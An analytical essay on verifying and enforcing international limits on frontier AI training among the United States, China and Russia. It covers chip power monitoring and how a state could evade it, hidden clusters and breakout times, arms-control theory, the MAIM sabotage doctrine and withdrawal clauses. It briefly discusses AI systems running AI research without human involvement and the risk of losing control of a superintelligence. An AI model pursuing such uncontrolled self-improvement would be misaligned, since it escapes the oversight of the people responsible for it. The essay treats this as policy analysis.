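A data centre that trains a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors could try to tell them apart by measuring the chips' power use. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a finished model uses 20%. A cheating developer could slow its training down to 20%, which would take twice as long but look like running a finished model. To make this harder, inspectors could read the code once, record the power pattern of the approved work, and afterwards check only that the pattern stayed the same. Because these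 inspectors would see extremely valuable secrets, they might have to live on site with little outside contact until the secrets were out of date.

Another method limits the connections between chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but not the volume of data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the links with cameras and ordinary network equipment, without seeing any code. But the limits might also block legitimate work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat them.

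A third approach resembles financial auditing. The operator keeps a record of everything its chips do, and inspectors repeat random parts of that work in a data centre both sides trust. They then check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were available. The result is never exact, and a small gap matters more in a large country. Suppose the records leave 5% of the chips' time unexplained:

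| Declared chips | Unexplained operations per month | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 16 years |
| 1 million | 5 × 10^25 | 2 months |

The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as the H100 did in the earlier example. An error that is harmless in one data centre could hide a frontier model if it occurred across a whole country.

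Devices could do much of this work automatically. In one design, a small secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed case, records what the chip does, and disables it if somebody opens the case. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to three years, or two to five if manufacturers have to build the functions into new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre's chips and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence for other checks without requiring a device on each chip, but it doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

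The main difficulty is that each side has to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would have reason to worry about hidden flaws in a device designed around American chips, and American officials would have the same worry about one that Chinese engineers had helped design. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around all such devices until there has been much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart warn that security designed to resist a thousand human experts could fail against 100,000 AI agents of similar ability, and that hardware is slow to replace.

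### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees can expose a breach anywhere in the system, including a false register or a tampered device. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview engineers in private, and offer rewards and protection to people who report violations. Baker and colleagues think states could introduce these methods more quickly than any others.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each of 500 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project within a year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. With only 20 employees, the chance would be about 10%. If AI agents took over more of the engineering, fewer people would have to know.

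The assumption of independence in this calculation is unrealistic, because fear of punishment can silence a whole workforce at once. This helps to explain why no insider confirmed the Soviet biological weapons programme to the West for so many years. Baker and colleagues suggest ways of protecting whistleblowers from their own governments, but insiders would find a promise of protection hard to believe if their country's security services could ignore it.

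Testimony would matter even more if an agreement restricted research into better algorithms, because there would often be no large data centre to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to check such limits and warns that publishing these methods could help people evade them.

### Why three weak checks may not make a strong one

Suppose three checks would each have some chance of catching the same breach: 50% for chip counting, 40% for satellite images and 30% for whistleblowers. If the checks are independent, the breach escapes only if all three fail:

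chance that all three fail = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

Three mediocre checks together would catch almost four breaches in five if they failed independently. But the same precautions can defeat several checks. A government that kept a small, loyal team in a disguised building, using chips that never appeared in any register, would weaken all three.

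If there is a 30% chance that the government finds a plan that defeats every check, the chance of catching the breach falls from 79% to 65%. This assumes that the checks work better in the remaining cases, so that their overall success rates stay at 50%, 40% and 30%. In a still worse case, satellites and whistleblowers would expose only breaches that chip counting had already found, and the combined chance would be only 50%.

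Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification as "largely independent". The layers are chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These methods fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip, for example, doesn't make an engineer less likely to report a violation. But some share weaknesses. Whistleblowing, interviews and human spying become less useful if few people know about a violation, and taps and sensors are useless at a site inspectors don't know exists.

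Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheating state will choose the easiest route. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing forbidden training in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a secret one, the state would build the secret one. The overall chance of detection would then be close to 20%, and better monitoring of declared sites would not raise it.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

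Inspectors also have to find a breach in time. Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to gain a dangerous advantage. Suppose a government has hidden 10,000 chips, about as many as the satellite test could reliably detect, and uses them to train a model with 10^26 operations:

10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

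Better algorithms shorten the time needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a state that started a year later could reach the same level in about 48 days. Scher and Thiergart used an older estimate of a threefold gain each year, which would give 96 days.

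| Hidden chips | Today | One year later, threefold progress | One year later, sixfold progress | Two years later, sixfold progress each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 5 days | Less than a day |

Shorter training also gives inspectors less time, so their chance of discovering the cluster can fall sharply even if their methods stay just as good. If they had a 20% chance of discovering it in any month, they would have an 88% chance over 290 days but only a 30% chance over 48 days.

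Some models have come close to the frontier with far less than 10^26 operations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They considered both models near-frontier. The 10,000 hidden chips could complete the larger of these training runs in about two weeks, and a rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss both. For many other models, developers have published too little for outsiders to estimate training compute confidently.

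The example makes cheating look easier than it would be, because a developer also needs chips and time for the many experiments it runs before the final training run. The cheater's advantage also depends on whether the agreement slows development or stops it. If development only slowed, compliant laboratories would also benefit from better algorithms and might stay ahead of the secret project. If they had stopped completely, a secret project that matched today's best model could soon surpass it.

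Lower thresholds would catch smaller projects but require far more inspections. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Satellites would not help find a group that small.

### Why arms control is rare

Governments rarely let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though doing so could solve many of these problems. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason is a conflict between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the inspecting state could use the information to attack or outcompete it.

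In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other could monitor it. A deal requires a chance of detection high enough to make secret arming unattractive, and openness low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If deterring secret arming takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first condition is:

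(s + d × (1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects it if it does not. V is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state would gain from the new weapons, and k is what it would spend on the attempt. With invented values of 2 for V, 10 for G and 0.1 for k:

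| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 94% |

Suppose inspections could raise detection to 60% before they revealed too much. A deal would then be possible if it needed less detection than that, but not if it needed more. This is a serious problem for AI because better algorithms speed up secret progress, which raises the level of detection a deal needs.

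Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would notice any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. On this view, distrust blocks agreements mainly because the inspections that could replace trust are dangerous.

By 1996, for example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Its leaders feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

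Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors might expose weaknesses, while France refused to rely on German promises without inspections. The powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Many Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Other scholars blame domestic politics or a desire for superiority. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are strong mainly because neither side will accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy them, and that even a state that wants superiority would prefer to spend less getting there. Their model also assumes that monitoring may miss a breach but never reports one that did not happen. This assumption fits AI badly, because an unusual pattern of power use might come from a new but legal program, and a false accusation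 could destroy an agreement both sides were keeping.

### Data centres with commercial and military users

The conflict is especially sharp when the site being inspected also holds other secrets. In a shared data centre, one hall might run a shopping website's chatbot while the next analyses satellite pictures for an army. An inspector checking for a forbidden training run could learn how much computing the army uses, how the operator protects it, and which power lines or cooling plants a saboteur should attack. Access to the computers could also expose models worth billions of dollars.

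Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky in an open country where private companies own the sites, because outsiders already know more about the sites, which also contain fewer state secrets. This would favour the United States over China and Russia. But American companies have more valuable models to lose, and a commercial data centre that also does military work loses much of this advantage.

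*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states may want to limit a technology's military use without giving up its civilian benefits. Cutting power to a suspicious data centre would reliably stop forbidden training, but it could also disrupt hospitals and banks that rely on the centre.

One solution is to move military work to separate sites that the agreement doesn't cover. A government could then move forbidden training there too, unless the agreement limited how many chips an exempt site may have. On the figures above, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about eight years on 1,000 chips today, but a year later, reaching the same level of ability might take only 16 months. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and other countries would still need a way to check the number of chips.

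Harack and colleagues prefer a system that would reveal only whether a data centre's work had followed the rules. Special hardware in each data centre would record its activity, and a separate data centre that both sides had inspected would check the records. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments invested seriously, but nobody has shown that it would resist a determined major power.

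If it worked, it would bring AI closer to the case in which Coe and Vaynman expect a deal to be possible. A deal does not require complete certainty about compliance. Secretary of State George Shultz, defending the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, told Congress that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

### When most of the inspections are in the United States

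Countries that agree to the same rules may still face different levels of inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future in which an American company, working with the government, builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the system will quickly lead to superintelligence and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a possible nuclear conflict, the two countries agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has few chips.

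The scenario is meant as a plausible story rather than a forecast, and is set in early 2026, which has now passed. But the imbalance is real. Epoch AI puts the United States' share of computing power at 72% and China's at about 10%, so inspections in proportion to computing power would mean roughly seven in the United States for every one in China.

This would make American consent hard to get. Chinese inspectors could learn far more about American technology than American inspectors would learn about China's, and the agreement would slow the country that was ahead. US agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, so opponents would see inspections as another chance to copy. In the story, Washington agrees because it fears war. That consent might last only as long as the threat remained believable.

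In Scher and Thiergart's story, China receives the compensation, which might be older American models or a share of the economic gains. Washington would need something different, such as wide powers to search for hidden chips in China. Beijing can already see that the United States has enormous data centres and wants to know what they do, while Washington may doubt that it has found all of China's. Pairing strict monitoring in America with intrusive searches in China would make an agreement more balanced, but it would also expose more Chinese secrets. Russia would complicate the bargain because it could ask for the same access to American sites while having very little of its own to inspect.

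### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals could develop some of the necessary tools together before they agreed on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation in each of four research areas could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give somebody a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw.

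| Area | What rivals could share at fairly low risk | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Revealing details of hardware, or building in a secret way to cheat |
| Protocols and good practice | Safety procedures and a common definition of an AI incident | States may shape the standards to suit their own industries |
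| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | Shared computers could also train dangerous models |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities may help to improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judged it easier to cooperate on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it is less likely to produce a more capable model. Protocols mostly record knowledge that both sides have. Engineers could reduce the risk of hidden flaws by publishing their designs and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

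The study based these judgements on examples and did not measure the risks or compare the benefits. All its authors worked at institutions in Europe or North America, so Chinese or Russian experts might rank the areas differently. A Chinese official, for instance, might worry more about verification devices that depend on American chips.

The ranking raises a doubt about the US–China dialogue, because the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is in one of the more difficult areas. Tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would be especially sensitive. A shared definition of an AI incident would be less risky, and the incident channel still lacks one.

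In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare verification methods, and this helped later negotiations. A similar experiment with AI could start in one commercial data centre in each country, running an old model whose secrets no longer mattered. Engineers from each side could then try to defeat the other's monitoring equipment before either government had to rely on it.

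## What would deter cheating and withdrawal

Detecting a forbidden training run does not stop it. Inside a country, the police and the courts would then take over, but nobody has that role between the United States, China and Russia. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action against a state, but each of the three can veto the order. Even without the veto, using force against a state with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads would mean war.

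The United States, China and Russia have all ignored international rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued it.

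The other parties to an AI agreement would therefore have to punish a breach themselves, usually at some cost to their own countries. A government tempted to cheat will ask whether they would really do it. It has reason to comply if:

chance of detection × chance of a response × cost of the response > gain from cheating

If inspectors have a 60% chance of finding a breach and the other side then has a 50% chance of acting, deterrence requires a punishment more than 3.3 times as large as the cheater's gain. If the chance of a response were 90%, 1.9 times would be enough. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that states publicly agree to punish cheating by more than the advantage it brings. He hopes that a future superintelligence would also treat this agreement as guidance on how to remedy the breach. That would help only if the AI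 cared about such guidance, and whether it would is part of the safety problem the agreement is meant to address.

The timing of a punishment matters as much as its severity. A state that gained lasting dominance by cheating could prevent the punishment, so other states have to respond before the forbidden project succeeds.

### Matching the breach, sanctions and lost benefits

The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how believable each threat would be.

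| Response | Against the United States | Against China | Against Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the breach | Believable, but China has far fewer chips | Believable | Believable for military AI, almost meaningless for frontier models |
| Trade and chip sanctions | Partly, if China imposes them | Partly, since Washington already withholds the best chips | Weak from Washington, strong from Beijing if it were willing |
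| Withdrawing shared benefits | Weak, since it would supply most of them | Moderate | Potentially strong |
| Sabotage | Believable as a way to cause delay | Believable as a way to cause delay | Possible, but there is little to sabotage |
| Military force | Barely believable | Barely believable | Barely believable |

The most credible threat is to resume development if another country cheats, because a government that no longer feels protected by an agreement wants to do that anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States could therefore discover Chinese cheating a few months late and still recover. China is already behind, so it would have no such margin if the United States cheated.

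However, responding to a breach in kind may end the agreement while the breach continues. In 2014 the United States said that a new Russian cruise missile violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied this and kept the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019 and started developing missiles of its own.

Sanctions work best when the state imposing them still has something valuable to withhold. Washington could go beyond its present chip controls by cutting off spare parts for chipmaking machines or access to American banks. China also has strong leverage. When it restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets in 2025, some carmakers had to stop production lines. Each government could hurt the other badly, but it would also hurt its own companies, which would lobby against a long dispute over a breach they could not see. Heavy Western sanctions since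 2022 have not stopped Russia's war in Ukraine. China could hurt Russia much more, because it is Russia's main trading partner and the source of most of its AI models, but it has shown little wish to use that position.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubts that China would submit to penalties at all (NIPP, 2026). It argues that Beijing has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement. The United States has also weakened enforcement by blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to decide new cases since 2019.

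The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reward members with security and access to AI infrastructure, which the other members could take away after a breach. This threat works only for benefits that members receive continuously, such as computing time, because nobody can take back a model that a state has already downloaded. The draft also mentions sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a forbidden project. At first, its governing council would consist only of the United States and China, so if either broke the rules, it would be one of the two members judging the breach.

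### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of deterrence in AI relies on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their argument has four steps:

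1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Their survival is at risk either way.
2. The rivals will therefore attack the project before it is complete.
3. They are able to do so. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Underground ones take three to five times as long to build, for several hundred billion dollars, and remain open to hackers and disloyal employees.
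4. Every government can foresee this, so none will make an open bid for dominance.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

The attacks would become more severe if milder ones failed. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Saboteurs could then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. Open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems would come next, followed by strikes on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. The last resort would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

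Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers and needs no treaty, but must be maintained. They say governments should explain to each other what they would attack and when, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable. They argue that inspections would help attackers spare data centres that only run chatbots, but deny that they are recommending attacks. They expect the standoff to end eventually in a slow recursion under international supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

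They also think states will break any AI treaty not backed by a threat of force. If they are right, sabotage would provide the enforcement that other researchers' proposed limits on development lack.

### Whether the threat already restrains anyone

There is little public evidence that the threat of sabotage already deters AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI. Companies that expected rivals to wreck such a project would presumably be more hesitant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks in its critique *Refining MAIM* (2025) why states, apart from imposing export controls, are not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Covert sabotage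 may have happened, but it would not deter anyone if the victim mistook it for a software fault.

States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targeted countries could retaliate with an arsenal comparable to that of the United States, China or Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

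Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

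Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how quickly a chain of plausible claims becomes improbable.

### The main objections and the replies

MAIM needs a red line, a point at which a state knows its rival will act. A nuclear missile launch is an obvious one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI has no equivalent, because a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that fully automated AI research is a very late place to draw the line, and that a model built for ordinary programming will also be better at AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think early stages of the feedback loop of AI improving AI may already be visible in the work of AI coding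 agents.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a laboratory could go from letting AI do 80% of its research this year to 90% next year without any single event that would alert its rivals.

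They would also have trouble seeing such a change from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was trying to build superintelligence. Or it might miss a better algorithm, as American officials failed to foresee the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

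False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies would notice 80% of real bids, but would also raise an alarm in 10% of the years without one:

real alarms = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

false alarms = 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

About 70% of the alarms would be false. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a government's promise to attack after an alarm makes each false alarm more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to solve the problem, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections before it can threaten the right target.

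Another objection is that sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restore a saved copy if somebody corrupts a model. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. After Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026, most services were soon running again. Developers could also spread their computing over more sites. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

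Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the best hardware still depends on huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even an undeterred state would move more slowly and reveal its intentions by fortifying its sites. Sabotage is therefore useful for delaying a rival, but delay is much less than the stable standoff in the original theory.

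Escalation is probably the greatest danger of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might be too afraid to sabotage an American project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if hackers could no longer get into the laboratories, only the threat of missiles would remain.

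*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence is more stable. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. With D at 100 and I at 1, the prize has to exceed 910 if π is 10%, but only about 12 if π is 90%. Submarines and other hidden weapons keep π low, so waiting is safe. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to human-level AI could not retaliate and would also suffer if the winner lost control, which would make waiting dangerous. But Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every warhead. If he is right, the loser could still retaliate and would have less reason to sabotage a rival.

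Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works by prevention, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. That comparison offers little reassurance to the United States, China and Russia, which, unlike Iran, already have nuclear weapons.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Dispersal and protection would make surprise attacks less tempting. But inspectors would have trouble finding hidden and scattered data centres, so a government may have to choose between protecting its AI from attack and making its promises easy to check.

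A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit not to use a decisive advantage against other countries if it gained one. According to the paper, this is difficult if those countries are already convinced that it would, but more promising while they are unsure. Delaney suggests building American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that Washington would constrain itself that much.

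### Three powers, one with little to lose

The word "mutual" fits the United States and China, since each has large AI projects that the other could damage. Russia has few, so if it sabotaged an American data centre, a similar attack on a Russian one would be a small punishment. Washington would have to threaten something else, such as Russia's power grid or armed forces. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, because it cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

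An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove this danger. If they built a superintelligence slowly and together, Russia would still face a system it did not control, and could threaten the joint project unless it had a share in the benefits or a role in supervision.

A third power also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. But the victim will still want to respond. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run and left Chinese-looking traces, Washington might end its agreement with Beijing over an attack China had not carried out. China could deny responsibility through the incident channel, but it would also do so if it were guilty.

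More observers also produce more false alarms. If one rival has a 10% chance each year of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in five years is 41%. With two such rivals acting independently, it is 65%.

### Withdrawal clauses and the speed of AI

A state can escape its obligations without cheating, because most arms-control treaties allow a member to leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It has to explain why and give notice, typically three or six months in advance, and it remains bound until that period ends. Great powers would hardly sign without such a clause, and the notice period gives the other members time to persuade the state to stay or prepare for its departure.

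How much warning a notice period gives depends on the technology. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the treaty on missile defences, but didn't install its first long-range interceptors in Alaska until 2004, so Russia had plenty of time to adjust.

AI moves faster. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Suppose that this length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, about the pace METR reported in November 2026, and that the best models can manage 27-hour tasks when a state gives notice. Then:

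growth during the notice period = 2^(months of notice ÷ 3.6)

| Notice period | Agreement that uses it | Growth | Task length, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1972 treaty on missile defences | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | Paris climate agreement | 10 times | 272 hours |

By this measure, the tasks models can complete would grow from just over three working days to about two working weeks during a six-month notice period. The trend comes from developers working without limits, so a state restarting a halted programme might need more time. A state that had quietly prepared might need less, and a secret training run could finish before a three-month period ended.

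A longer notice period may not solve the problem, because a government that discovered a rival's breach would not want to wait a year before responding while the rival's models improved tenfold. An agreement could release the other members at once after a proven breach, but they might disagree about whether the breach had been proven. A state in a hurry can also ignore the notice requirement. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served almost all of its three months' notice in 1993, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

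North Korea acquired nuclear technology while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then withdrew. A state could do the same with AI by building up permitted data centres and then leaving the agreement with all of its chips. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to demand a right to the return of their equipment if a buyer left the treaty. Chip suppliers could ask for the same right. However, it would not constrain a state that made its own chips, and nobody could easily collect chips from a nuclear power.

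Physical delays would be harder to evade than legal ones. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which several states could use together to shut down a project. If large groups of chips needed new authorisation from both Washington and Beijing every few weeks, a government that withdrew would first have to replace or break the locks. That might take longer than any notice period, but the arrangement would also let either government shut down the other's data centres in a dispute unrelated to AI.

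## Russia: weak in AI, strong enough to obstruct

Russia has few large clusters of AI chips. If the United States and China jointly controlled off-switches for such clusters, they could limit frontier models without Russia's cooperation, at least for a while. They would need its cooperation on nuclear command, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, because Russia can do harm in all three areas without a leading model.

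### What Russia could obstruct

Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers automated part of the nuclear command system by building Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. If Russia replaced those officers with an AI system, American and Chinese restraint would not prevent a mistaken Russian launch.

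Conventional forces could also start a war that nobody intended. According to an *Economist* article summarised in РБК's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), robotic military systems can make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences. A clash between two armies using AI could then escalate out of control.

Russia is gaining experience with military AI in a large war, while China has not fought one since 1979. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are reshaping the battlefield in Ukraine. Such drones do not need a frontier model, so a cap on large training runs would not affect them. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone that can choose its own targets, carried a small Nvidia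 processor in a Chinese-made minicomputer.

Russian hackers can download Chinese open-weight models, so they do not need a Russian frontier model. In 2017, well before such models existed, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that wiped computers in Ukraine and then spread around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

At the UN, Russia can veto monitoring as well as punishment. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that had tracked breaches of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. China abstained. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries later set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate. The parties to an AI agreement could respond to a Russian veto in the same way, but their inspectors would have no right to enter a country without its consent.

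Russia could also shelter people who break the rules. It has long tolerated criminal hackers who avoid Russian targets. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of one such group, REvil, at Washington's request, which suggests Russia could act against these hackers when it wanted to. The two governments' cooperation on cybercrime collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Russia might treat an AI developer trying to escape American and Chinese limits in a similar way, protecting the developer for as long as that was useful and making an arrest once Moscow could get something in return.

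### The case for starting without Russia

The opposing argument is that Russia lacks the chips to break an agreement on frontier models, so the United States and China can deal with Russia later. The best available figures partly support this. bne IntelliNews reported that unofficial imports of AI servers into Russia fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. A server usually holds eight chips. For illustration, the table takes "thousands" as 3,000 servers and "dozens" as 50, and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, like the H100 in the earlier examples. It also assumes that algorithms become six times as efficient each year.

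| Hardware | Time for a run of 10^26 operations today | Time to reach the same ability if the run starts a year later | If it starts two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 servers (400 chips) | 20 years | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| 3,000 servers (24,000 chips) | 4 months | 20 days | 3 days |

The 2026 imports could not support a dangerous project soon. The 2024 imports could if one project controlled all of them, but these servers probably belong to many owners who need them for other work. Better algorithms weaken this argument more, because a project with only 400 chips that started two years from now would take about seven months to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today. If an agreement also slowed research into algorithms, Russia could safely stay outside for longer.

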